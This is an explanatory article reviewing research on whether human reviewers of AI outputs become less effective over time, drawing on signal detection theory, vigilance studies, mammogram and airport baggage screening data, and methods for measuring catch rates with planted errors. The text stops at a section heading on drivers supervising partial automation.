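# Does human review of AI outputs get worse as reviewers grow used to a system?

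## What it means for human review to get worse

Human review of AI outputs means having a person check what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. A radiologist checks a diagnostic program's findings. A moderator rules on posts that a classifier has flagged. A programmer reads a pull request, a proposed code change that other people review before merging it, which an AI agent may now have written. People who let an agent work on their own computer also act as reviewers when they answer a permission prompt, the agent's request for approval before it carries out an action. Many laws and company policies rely on these people as a safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the safeguard weakens with use because "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper based on four decades of research into people who supervise machines.

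Suppose a reviewer rejects 11 of every 100 outputs in month one and 3 of every 100 in month six. The reviewer may have grown careless, the AI system may have improved, or the reviewer may have learned which odd-looking outputs are harmless. Either of the last two would be good news. The rejection rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Rates and time scales

Error prevalence is the share of outputs that are faulty before anyone reviews them. The catch rate is the share of those faulty outputs that the reviewer stops, and the approval rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer lets through. An organisation can usually get the approval rate from its logs. The catch rate is much harder to measure, because a faulty output that the reviewer missed looks the same in the logs as a good one.

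Human review can get worse over minutes or over months, and researchers use different terms for the two. Psychologists use "vigilance decrement" for a fall in the share of rare targets a person detects as time on a task increases, which they usually measure within one session. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), reports that performance tends to drop steeply early in a session and then level off or decline more slowly, as it did in Norman Mackworth's clock experiments of the 1940s. In some laboratory tasks the drop comes within three minutes, and experimenters can produce it several times in one session. A reviewer could therefore get worse during each day's work and recover by the next morning, without any decline over the course of a year.

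Other changes can develop over weeks and months. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal or request, and a permission prompt that appears fifty times a day may well cause it. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its failures warrant, typically after a run of good performance. Deskilling means losing the ability to do or judge a task unaided after relying on a system for it. Trust calibration, by contrast, means adjusting reliance on a system to match its reliability, so a reviewer who calibrates well will check a good system less.

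Two more terms describe a reviewer's behavior, however it arose. Rubber-stamping is approving an output without examining it. Automation bias is following a system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Either can occur on a reviewer's first day, so finding one in a workplace is not by itself evidence that review there has got worse.

### Separating a duller eye from a higher threshold

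Signal detection theory splits a change in a reviewer's performance into two parts, a change in sensitivity and a change in decision threshold. Each output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects it if that suspicion exceeds their decision threshold, written c. Faulty outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but a clumsy good output can arouse more than a smooth faulty one. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer can tell faulty outputs from good ones, regardless of how willing they are to reject.

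Both come from two observable numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, in other words the catch rate. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 10% becomes about −1.28. The formulas assume that suspicion spreads equally widely for both kinds of output. A c of zero puts the threshold midway between the two averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper that applies the same formulas to the question of when language models act, follows the usual convention of calling a positive c "conservative". The word can mislead here, because an observer who is conservative about raising the alarm is a reviewer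 who is lenient towards the machine.

In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 1,000 outputs are faulty. In month one, the reviewer catches 80% of the faults and wrongly rejects 10% of the good outputs. The reviewer's d′, which measures the ability to tell good outputs from faulty ones, is about 2.1 (0.84 + 1.28), and the approval rate is about 89%. By month six, d′ is unchanged, but the reviewer needs to be more suspicious before rejecting an output and wrongly rejects only 2% of the good ones. The catch rate therefore falls to about 53%, approvals rise to 97%, and missed faults rise from four to nine or ten per 1,000 outputs.

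The table compares this reviewer with three others who started from the same place.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Good outputs wrongly rejected | d′ | c | Approval rate | Faults let through (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 89% | 4 |
| Month six, higher threshold | 53% | 2% | 2.1 | 0.99 | 97% | 9–10 |
| Month six, better eye | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 0.61 | 96% | 4 |
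| Month six, sensitivity halved | 62% | 23% | 1.1 | 0.22 | 77% | 7–8 |
| Month six, half the outputs approved unread | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.95 | 94% | 12 |

A rising approval rate is poor evidence that a reviewer has lost the ability to judge. When faults are rare, nearly all the change in the rate comes from how the reviewer treats good outputs. A reviewer who has become more lenient and one who has become more skilled have approval rates within a percentage point of each other, though the lenient one lets through more than twice as many faults. The reviewer whose sensitivity has halved, with the same threshold as before, approves fewer outputs, because more good ones now look suspicious.

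The bottom row shows a limit of the method. This reviewer judges half the outputs exactly as well as in month one and approves the rest without checking them. The formulas still give a lower sensitivity and a higher threshold, as they would if the reviewer had become worse at telling good outputs from bad. Distinguishing skipped checks from a real loss of ability takes further evidence, such as a record of which outputs the reviewer opened and for how long.

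Vigilance research has run into the same difficulty. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that researchers have long equated the vigilance decrement with a loss of sensitivity while measuring only the detection rate, which also falls when people raise their threshold. False alarms should distinguish the two, since they increase when sensitivity drops and decrease when the threshold rises. But in the classic tasks, people raise so few false alarms to begin with that the number has no room to fall, and the two changes look the same. A reviewer who almost never rejects a good output poses the same problem. Where researchers have separated the causes, a change in threshold often accounts for much of the decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study in which a higher threshold, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention all contributed to the decrement.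 They also describe later studies using the same approach, in which only the threshold and the lapses predicted it.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the framework to people who oversee AI, with inaccurate and unfair outputs as the signals to detect. The framework fits unfairness less well, because researchers must decide which outputs count as unfair before they can compute a catch rate.

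### Lapsed attention, lost skill and justified trust

A reviewer may check less because they have stopped paying attention, have lost the skill to check, or have good reason to trust the system. Shorter shifts might help a tired reviewer but would not help one who can no longer recognize a fault, and a reviewer who is right to trust the system needs no remedy.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described both lapsed attention and lost skill in the operators of chemical plants and other automated processes. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also will not monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time.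 Making them keep a log does not cure this, as "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Likewise, a click on "approve" does not prove that a reviewer read the AI's output.

Bainbridge argued that physical and mental skills decay without use. An expert operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one by the time an alarm sounds and the job calls for more skill than usual. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop it only through practice with feedback. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on the expertise of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations of operators would never acquire. Someone who learns a trade with AI assistance from the start is in the same position as those later operators. They have not deskilled, because they never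 had the skill, so a study that follows individuals over time would find no decline in them.

Part of the problem Bainbridge described is not a decline, because it can exist from the start. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a reviewer cannot check each decision against their own judgement and can only ask whether the result seems acceptable.

Justified trust needs a rule for when checking is worth the trouble. A check pays only when

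error prevalence × catch rate × loss from a missed fault > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of outputs are faulty, a careful reader catches 80% of the faults, and each missed fault does $500 of damage. Reading an output then saves $8 on average, so it is worth doing if it takes $5 of the reviewer's time. If the system improves until only 0.5% of outputs are faulty, reading saves $2, and the reviewer's time is better spent elsewhere. But if each missed fault does $5,000 of damage, reading saves $20 even with the improved system. At the original fault rate and damage, a half-hearted reviewer who catches only 40% of faults saves $4 per output for $5 of time, so a manager could reasonably conclude that the reviewer should either check carefully or skip the review.

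A similar calculation gives the best threshold once the reviewer has read the output. The reviewer should reject whenever the evidence favours "faulty" over "good" by more than a certain ratio. That ratio is the number of good outputs per faulty one, divided by how many times worse a missed fault is than a wrong rejection. The best threshold, c, is the ratio's natural logarithm, divided by d′. In the worked example, the month-one threshold of 0.22 is right if a missed fault is about 31 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If that remains true, the month-six threshold of 0.99 is right if faults have fallen from 2% of outputs to 0.4%, but too lenient if the system has not improved. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who design tests of how well people work with an AI assistant, also treat over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient given the harm errors do, in *Measuring the Human Contribution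 When AI Is Allowed*.

Earning this trust takes more experience than people tend to suppose. If a fault does $500 of damage, a check costs $5, and a careful reader misses one fault in five, checking costs more than it saves when fewer than 1.25% of outputs are faulty. A reviewer who has carefully read 100 outputs and found no faults still can't rule out a fault rate of 3%. It takes about 300 outputs with no faults found to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.25%. That confidence holds only while the system stays the same, and a reviewer who has stopped reading will be slow to learn that it has changed. The reviewer also spends the time on checking while a patient or customer suffers the loss from a missed fault, so checking can stop being worthwhile for the reviewer long before it stops being worthwhile for everyone together.

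In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents reported checking less for a mix of good and bad reasons. They did so when stakes were low or when they were confident in the AI, as the rule recommends, but also when they were short of time or not much interested in the task. A shortage of time at least makes a check harder to fit in, but a lack of interest has no bearing on how reliable the system is. Some had cut back without noticing, and one started verifying things again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

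Justified trust is hard to rule out from records of behaviour, because a reviewer who correctly expects fewer faults should put less effort into looking for them. A drop in effort is therefore compatible with both calibrated trust and habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code by AI agents, considers trust calibration, workload and habituation as explanations for rising approvals. It leans towards habituation partly because reviewers also wrote fewer comments, on the reasoning that reviewers with calibrated trust would have approved more but inspected as deeply as before. The study acknowledges that some of the reduction in effort may be rational.

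### When checking less counts as complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), published ten years after Bainbridge's paper, established complacency as a research subject. In the experiment, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at spotting the routine's failures than those with alternating reliability.

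Both groups had spent the same time at the screen, so tiredness alone does not explain the gap. The constant condition included a poor system as well as a good one, which suggests that predictability, and not just a good record, weakens monitoring. When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very well whether or not reliability varied. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Those conditions are closer to the work of a programmer who also has their own code to write than to that of a moderator who only reviews. The experiment provides less evidence about change over months, because each participant spent two hours with the system.

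If looking at the automated display means looking away from the steering, then looking at it less may be sensible. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal operator would have looked. Complacency means monitoring less than that. A missed failure does not establish complacency, because even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss whatever happens while they are rightly looking elsewhere. Similarly, a reviewer with good reason to read a random quarter of outputs will let through at least three quarters of the faults, however good they are at spotting them. Moray and Inagaki also objected to blaming the operator. *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

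Some data support the objection. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the optimal pattern of looking in a flight simulation with one automated task, and applies the calculation to results that other researchers had already published. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient.

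Moray and Inagaki are right about what a charge of complacency requires, and most claims that reviewers of AI have become complacent do not meet that standard. The standard is hard to apply outside a simulator, though. An experimenter knows how often the simulated system fails and how much harm each failure does, but the reviewer of an AI system has to guess both. Such guesses are central to Aerossurance's account of work by Gemma Innes-Jones, in which operators weigh the benefit of monitoring less against the risk of failure *as they perceive it*. In its example, from a railway near Doncaster in 2015, a track team walked back from a job unharmed while trains were still running, assumed the same walk would be safe after lunch, and had a near miss. One uneventful walk was very little evidence about the risk. A fault missed by a reviewer who monitors optimally also does as much damage as one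 missed by a complacent reviewer.

### What a convincing study needs

To establish that review gets worse with familiarity, a study has to follow the same reviewers over time. Comparing newcomers with veterans is not enough, because people who stay in a reviewing job may differ from those who leave, and veterans may have trained on an earlier version of the system. The study also has to cover the period its claim is about. Four laboratory sessions can show whether reviewers become complacent within an hour, but not what happens by the sixth month. If researchers record when in each session a fault appeared, they can also distinguish a decline within a session from a change over months.

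Measuring a decline in review requires many known errors. If reviewers see 20 faults a month, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 53% is a drop from 16 catches to 10 or 11, which could well be chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall of that size, researchers need close to 50 known faults in each period. If 2% of outputs are faulty, experts must verify some 2,500 outputs per period to find that many. Researchers or managers can reduce this work by using planted errors, which are known faults they insert into a reviewer's queue to measure the catch rate. They also need to record wrong rejections of good outputs to separate sensitivity from threshold.

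A study also has to control for improvement in the AI system, which can distort the result in either direction. A better system produces fewer faults, so reviewers approve more of its outputs. The remaining faults may also be subtler, so reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Both changes can happen even if the reviewers stay the same. Researchers can control for this by keeping the system unchanged during the study, or by planting equally difficult errors in month one and month six.

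Meeting these conditions would show that review had got worse, but not necessarily why. Testing reviewers without the AI at the start and end would show whether they had lost skill. Varying the stakes would help identify justified trust, because a reviewer who is sensibly saving effort should still read the outputs that could do serious damage. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes error detection and long-term performance among its proposed measures of oversight.

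Planted errors can change the reviewer behavior they are meant to measure. Adding 20 errors to a stream of 1,000 outputs that already contains 20 nearly doubles the error rate, and reviewers who notice may become more watchful than they would be in ordinary work. Bainbridge considered a similar method for keeping operators attentive but advised against it, arguing that operators who see a computer fail more often will stop trusting it. Researchers can limit these effects by planting few errors over a long period and telling reviewers afterwards which ones were planted.

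## Mammogram and baggage screening: does attention fade in real work?

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this in a laboratory. For two hours, RAF observers watched a clock hand that advanced in single steps, and had to report each time it jumped two steps at once. Their performance dropped after the first half-hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts for work that needs constant vigilance. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research that followed, Klein and Feltmate (2025) note that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on results could reduce or remove the decline, but urging observers to pay attention had no effect.

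Limits of this kind spread to other jobs. European airports must take security staff off X-ray screening after 20 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that this limit did not come from research on X-ray images, and that it probably came from vigilance experiments like Mackworth's.

Researchers have since tested for the half-hour decline in professional mammogram readers and baggage screeners. These workers searched the images themselves, with no machine's verdict to check, so their results cannot show whether people defer to a system they have come to trust. But like reviewers of AI outputs, they look for hours at a stream of items that are nearly all fine.

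### Lost sensitivity or a higher threshold

Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s over whether the vigilance decrement comes from lower sensitivity or a higher decision threshold. Donald Broadbent argued for a higher threshold at a symposium in 1961. He and Margaret Gregory published supporting experiments in 1963, although detections in those experiments had not declined. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor found a loss of sensitivity using a clock whose hand moved smoothly and occasionally paused.

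In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman, who later ran the complacency experiment with the flight simulator, proposed a way to reconcile such results. He argued that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, while the threshold rose in every kind of task. But a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found sensitivity losses in most of the 138 experimental conditions it covered, drawn from 42 studies, including many slow tasks and tasks that made no demand on memory.

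Thomson and colleagues then argued that many of the measured losses were artifacts of the shortage of false alarms that Skinner and Giesbrecht describe. They asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall over the session when the researchers included all the words. When they compared only the four-legged creatures with the other creatures, the threshold still rose but sensitivity held steady.

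Other researchers objected that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate take a middle position that fits the evidence. They accept that rare false alarms and lapses of attention can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but they don't think this justifies concluding that sensitivity never falls.

Observers' thresholds may rise because they learn how rare targets are, not because they are tired. According to one theory, observers start out expecting too many targets, then report fewer until their reports match the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this idea. If it is right, part of the vigilance decrement is learning, and rest will reduce that part only to the extent that it makes people forget what they have learned.

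By the early 1970s, Broadbent had also concluded that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. The jump of Mackworth's clock hand lasted only an instant, but a tumour on a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

### A million women's mammograms in England

In the English breast screening programme, two experts independently examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They usually read a batch in the same order. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for a large trial, raised the concern that both readers would then be least attentive for the same women. The trial ran in 46 centres for a year from 2012, and the second reader read half the batches in reverse order. This made no difference to the number of cancers found.

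The trial did keep a time-stamped record of every decision. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used it to study 360 readers as they examined the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and symptoms led to a diagnosis in another 2,046 within three years, so about 1% had the disease. The researchers measured time on task by counting how many women's mammograms a reader had examined since the last gap of 20 minutes or more.

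The study found no significant fall in cancer detection over 200 cases, more than two hours of work for most readers. But the recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th, and the average time per case fell from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. Nearly all the recalls that disappeared were false alarms. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between recall rates of 4.66% and 3.24% amounts to 28,400 women called back unnecessarily.

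This pattern could arise without any change in the readers if the women at the front of each batch happened to have more suspicious mammograms. The researchers checked this using the reversed batches, in which the two readers saw the same women in opposite orders. Both readers still recalled fewer women and worked faster as they went along. The researchers also considered whether quick readers with low recall rates chose longer sessions. They repeated the analysis using only sessions above a minimum length and found the same decline whichever minimum they used.

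After breaks, readers' false alarms rose again with no measurable gain in cancers found, which Mackworth's results would not have predicted. Their recall rate was about 5% at the start of a working day and somewhat lower when they resumed after shorter breaks, as if a short rest had only partly reset them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose when to take breaks, and work through several batches without interruption if they wish.

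That advice fits the evidence as long as the choice remains with the reader. Readers who are losing concentration can stop, so sessions that reach a 200th case are disproportionately ones in which the reader felt able to continue. Restricting the analysis to long sessions does not remove this selection effect. The study provides good grounds for abolishing compulsory breaks, but little evidence about what would happen if a manager made every reader do 200 cases.

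### The Norwegian data and the shifting threshold

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, had already done a similar analysis in Norway, with 148 radiologists and 610,104 women, and found a small fall in detection. Sensitivity, the share of cancers a radiologist flagged, fell from 88.6% at the 10th reading in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th and 84.8% at the 200th. False positives also fell, from 5.4% of readings at the 10th to 3.9% at the 200th. Median reading time dropped from 35 seconds at the 10th to 23 seconds at the 150th.

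The Norwegian data have two weaknesses that the English data largely avoid. The researchers counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so they did not count cancers that both overlooked. Some centres also seem to have moved suspicious cases to the front of the queue. Radiologists correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions, compared with 3.8 after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues excluded those first three positions from their main models, but they had no reversed batches to test whether the order of the remaining cases was neutral.

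A shift in threshold can account for both countries' results. If a reader's threshold for recall is low, nearly all the women just above it are healthy, so raising it a little prevents unnecessary recalls with almost no additional missed cancers. If the threshold is already high, more of the women just above it have cancer, so the same shift leads to more missed cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers may have started from a lower threshold than Norwegian readers. They add that the two populations differ in cancer risk and in how often women attend screening, which makes the results harder to compare.

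The Norwegian figures suggest that almost only the radiologists' threshold changed. Calculated from the published rates, d′ is 2.83 at the 10th reading and 2.80 at the 200th, while c rises from 0.21 to 0.37. The radiologists remained about as good at telling cancers from healthy tissue but became more reluctant to flag a possible cancer. The English researchers also report a rising threshold with no corresponding change in d′.

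The two studies also disagree less than their headlines suggest. In the English data, each further five cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by an estimated 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to odds about 8% lower, with an interval from 21% lower to 3% higher. The Norwegian detection rate fell by about 10% between the 10th reading and the 200th, well inside that range. Some loss is expected under the usual bell-curve assumptions. For a reader who starts out catching 80% of cancers, a threshold shift large enough to produce the English fall in recalls would lower the catch rate to about 74%. Finding no significant fall in a million women is strong evidence against a collapse of attention, but it doesn't rule out a modest drop in detection.

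### Pace, expertise and breaks

Mammogram readers differ from Mackworth's observers in several ways that might protect them from fading attention. They decide how long to look at each image. They are also highly practised, since English readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Experts can sometimes sense that an image is abnormal within a quarter of a second, and that first impression directs the rest of their search, so cutting the search short may reduce an expert's accuracy less than a novice's. Mammogram readers also know that a real patient may have cancer, while participants in a laboratory test have no such worry.

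Some of the evidence on pace comes from radiologists reading test sets with far more abnormal cases than a clinic would see. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six such studies in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*. The share of nodules that readers detected fell by 41 percentage points over 100 chest CT scans, which the software scrolled through at a fixed speed, and by eight points over 100 ordinary chest X-rays. Detection rose by 15 points in a session of only 27 mammograms. The studies differed in too many other ways to attribute the CT result to the fixed scrolling, but it is the kind of result one would expect if losing control of the pace does harm.

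Accuracy may also fall sooner when each case is more complex. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a study of readers learning to interpret a quick form of breast MRI, found that overall accuracy tended to worsen beyond 50 scans in a batch. Each MRI scan contains more images than a mammogram. Reviewers of long AI-written documents may therefore tire sooner than the English figures suggest.

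The case for breaks is weaker than the regulations suggest. In laboratory studies, breaks have often but not always reduced the decline. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) tested professional baggage screeners on a 60-minute simulated task. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Detection did not decline in either group, but the screeners who took breaks reported less distress.

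### Twenty minutes or sixty at the airport

Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month study at a working airport. They randomly assigned screeners to follow the 20-minute rule or to screen cabin bags for up to 60 minutes, with permission to stop earlier if they felt tired. The analysis covered 19 screeners under the 20-minute rule, 22 under the 60-minute limit and 436,512 X-ray images. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the passengers.

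The two groups detected almost the same share of test threats, 85.7% in the short sessions and 85.5% in the long ones. Within the long sessions, time on task made no clear difference to detection at low or average workloads. When bags came quickly, however, screeners sped up as the session went on and missed more threats. Only about 15% of the images came at such a high rate, so the effect on overall detection was small. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found a similar interaction between workload and time on task. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

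Most screeners in the long group worked for less than the 60 minutes allowed, and their average session lasted under 35 minutes. In a survey afterwards, screeners said the best session length was around half an hour. Buser and colleagues suggest extending the legal limit to 30 or 40 minutes, though their group averages alone might support a longer limit.

The experiment also measured change over months, which is rare. Detection rose slightly from the start of the study to the end in the long-session group and did not change measurably in the other group, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the groups differed. There was no sign that screeners got worse as they grew used to longer sessions. However, these screeners got immediate feedback on every test threat, which most people who review AI outputs do not.

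A decline does appear in a much larger dataset, even within the ordinary 20 minutes. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 test threats shown to 1,482 screeners over two years. Detection fell as a session went on, and fell faster when workloads were high. The decline was tiny, roughly 0.3 of a percentage point for each standard deviation of time on task. Differences between screeners were much larger, and the researchers expect choosing and training screeners well to help more than changing where they work.

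Both teams favour the explanation that people conserve mental resources by searching less, especially when they have a lot to get through. This accounts for screeners speeding up, which simple exhaustion does not. Neither team could establish whether the change was in screeners' ability to tell threats from harmless bags or in their threshold for rejecting a bag, because the airports did not record which rejected bags were harmless.

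These results suggest that, for a company that relies on people to review AI outputs, the length of the queue matters at least as much as the length of the shift. Reviewers may stay thorough for an hour if they set their own pace, but for only half an hour if they must clear a backlog.

### Why people miss rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, an effect that has little to do with how long they have been working. In their simulated baggage task, the share of threats that people missed was about four times as high when 1% of bags contained a threat as when 50% did. Wolfe, Karla Evans and Robyn Birdwell later tested mammogram readers. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press summary of that work, readers missed 30% of the cancers that the researchers had inserted into the readers' normal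 clinical work. They missed 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common.

When targets are rare, people seem to demand more evidence before calling something a target and to give up the search sooner. Donnelly and colleagues, in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), describe eye-tracking studies in which people looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), proposed another explanation for misses. They found that people had often seen the target but pressed the "nothing there" button too fast, and caught the mistake when given a chance to correct their last answer. This may explain many misses in quick laboratory tasks, but it fits clinical work less well, where readers spend half a minute or more on a case.

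The effects of rarity and time on task are hard to separate, because observers need time to learn that targets are rare. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, in their 2014 reanalysis, cite a baggage experiment with untrained observers in which misses increased over the session when 2% of bags held a target, but not when targets were common. The increase may have come from observers learning that targets were rare rather than from fading attention.

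This is the finding most likely to carry over to AI review, because faults become rarer as an AI system improves. Reviewers may then catch a smaller share of the remaining faults, even if they are neither tired nor complacent. Fewer faults can still get through overall. If faults fall from 50% of outputs to 1% and the miss rate quadruples, as in Wolfe's experiment, the number of faults that get through drops by more than 90%. But the reviewer contributes less, and a safety case that assumes the old catch rate will overstate the protection that review provides.

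Wolfe and colleagues also looked for remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a later study of the same problem, lists seven attempts, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was giving people short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

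### Planting threats in the queue

Airports use a related method every day. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or other forbidden item into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners do not know which bags the software has altered until they flag or clear one, when a message tells them that the threat was fictional or that they missed it. The software logs each result, which gives airports a running estimate of every screener's catch rate. The inserted images also expose screeners to threats more often than they would otherwise see them.

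It is less certain whether planted threats help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, using students who searched for the letter T among Ls. One in ten ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, each with a T and followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and false alarms stayed rare. Further experiments suggested that the extra displays helped by making the target seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

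The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When people searched for both Ts and Os, planting one letter more often mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking showed that this happened because the planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes without making the search more thorough. A company that plants invented citations in an AI system's reports may therefore train its reviewers to find invented citations but do little to help them spot a faulty calculation.

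Becker and colleagues think their results support the possibility of a direct benefit at airports, but they don't treat it as something anyone has shown there. One reason for caution is that in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, an experiment on simulated screening, inserting catch trials (planted targets) did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

The case for projected threats is stronger when they are used to measure performance, but they measure only how well screeners find the kinds of threat in the software's library. Screeners in the European airport studies caught more than 85% of projected threats. In an undercover test in the United States, cited by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, security staff missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives. The airports and procedures differed, so the gap does not measure the error in projected-threat scores, but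 it does show that a good score at one checkpoint does not guarantee that staff at another will stop a determined adversary.

### How many planted errors it takes to notice a decline

A catch rate from a handful of planted errors is mostly noise. If p₁ is the true catch rate in the first period and p₂ the true rate in the second, the number of planted errors needed in each period is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

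The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 80 planted errors per period. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many.

| Catch rate in first period | Catch rate in second period | Planted errors needed in each period |
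|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 20 |
| 80% | 60% | 80 |
| 80% | 70% | 290 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |
| 88.6% | 84.8% | 1,250 |

The bottom row is the Norwegian fall in detection between the 10th reading and the 200th. That change is too small for any hospital to detect in one radiologist by planting cancers, so finding it took millions of readings. The formula also assumes that the planted errors are equally hard in both periods and that one result does not influence the next. If reviewers warn each other about the test items, more planted errors are needed than the formula gives.

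Busy airports can test each screener often enough to detect a large decline. The long-session screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues saw an average of 287 planted threats each in 16 weeks, or nearly 80 a month, which is just enough to notice a fall in detection rate from 80% to 60% from one month to the next. They saw that many because each examined some 13,000 images, about 2% of which held a planted threat. At the same rate of planting, a programmer who reviews ten pull requests a day would need about 360 working days to see 80 planted errors, and the comparison requires two such periods.

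Many organisations will therefore have to pool their reviewers' results. One hundred people who each meet 20 planted errors per period supply 2,000 results, enough to detect a fall of about four percentage points in the group's average, provided that the reviewers' results do not rise and fall together. Pooled results cannot show which reviewers have stopped paying attention. Airports usually assess individual screeners once they have seen as few as 20 projected threats in six months, according to Latscha and colleagues. With so few, a supervisor could reliably detect a decline only if the screener's catch rate had halved.

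## Drivers supervising partial automation over several weeks

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Like reviewers of AI outputs, and unlike the mammogram readers and baggage screeners, these drivers supervise a machine that does the work, usually well. Researchers have filmed the same drivers for weeks in everyday traffic, which let them see whether individuals changed as they got used to the system.

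The field trials recorded where drivers looked and what they did with their hands. They did not measure how often drivers caught failures, because they took place on public highways and included no deliberate failures.

### Ten Volvo drivers and a corrected headline

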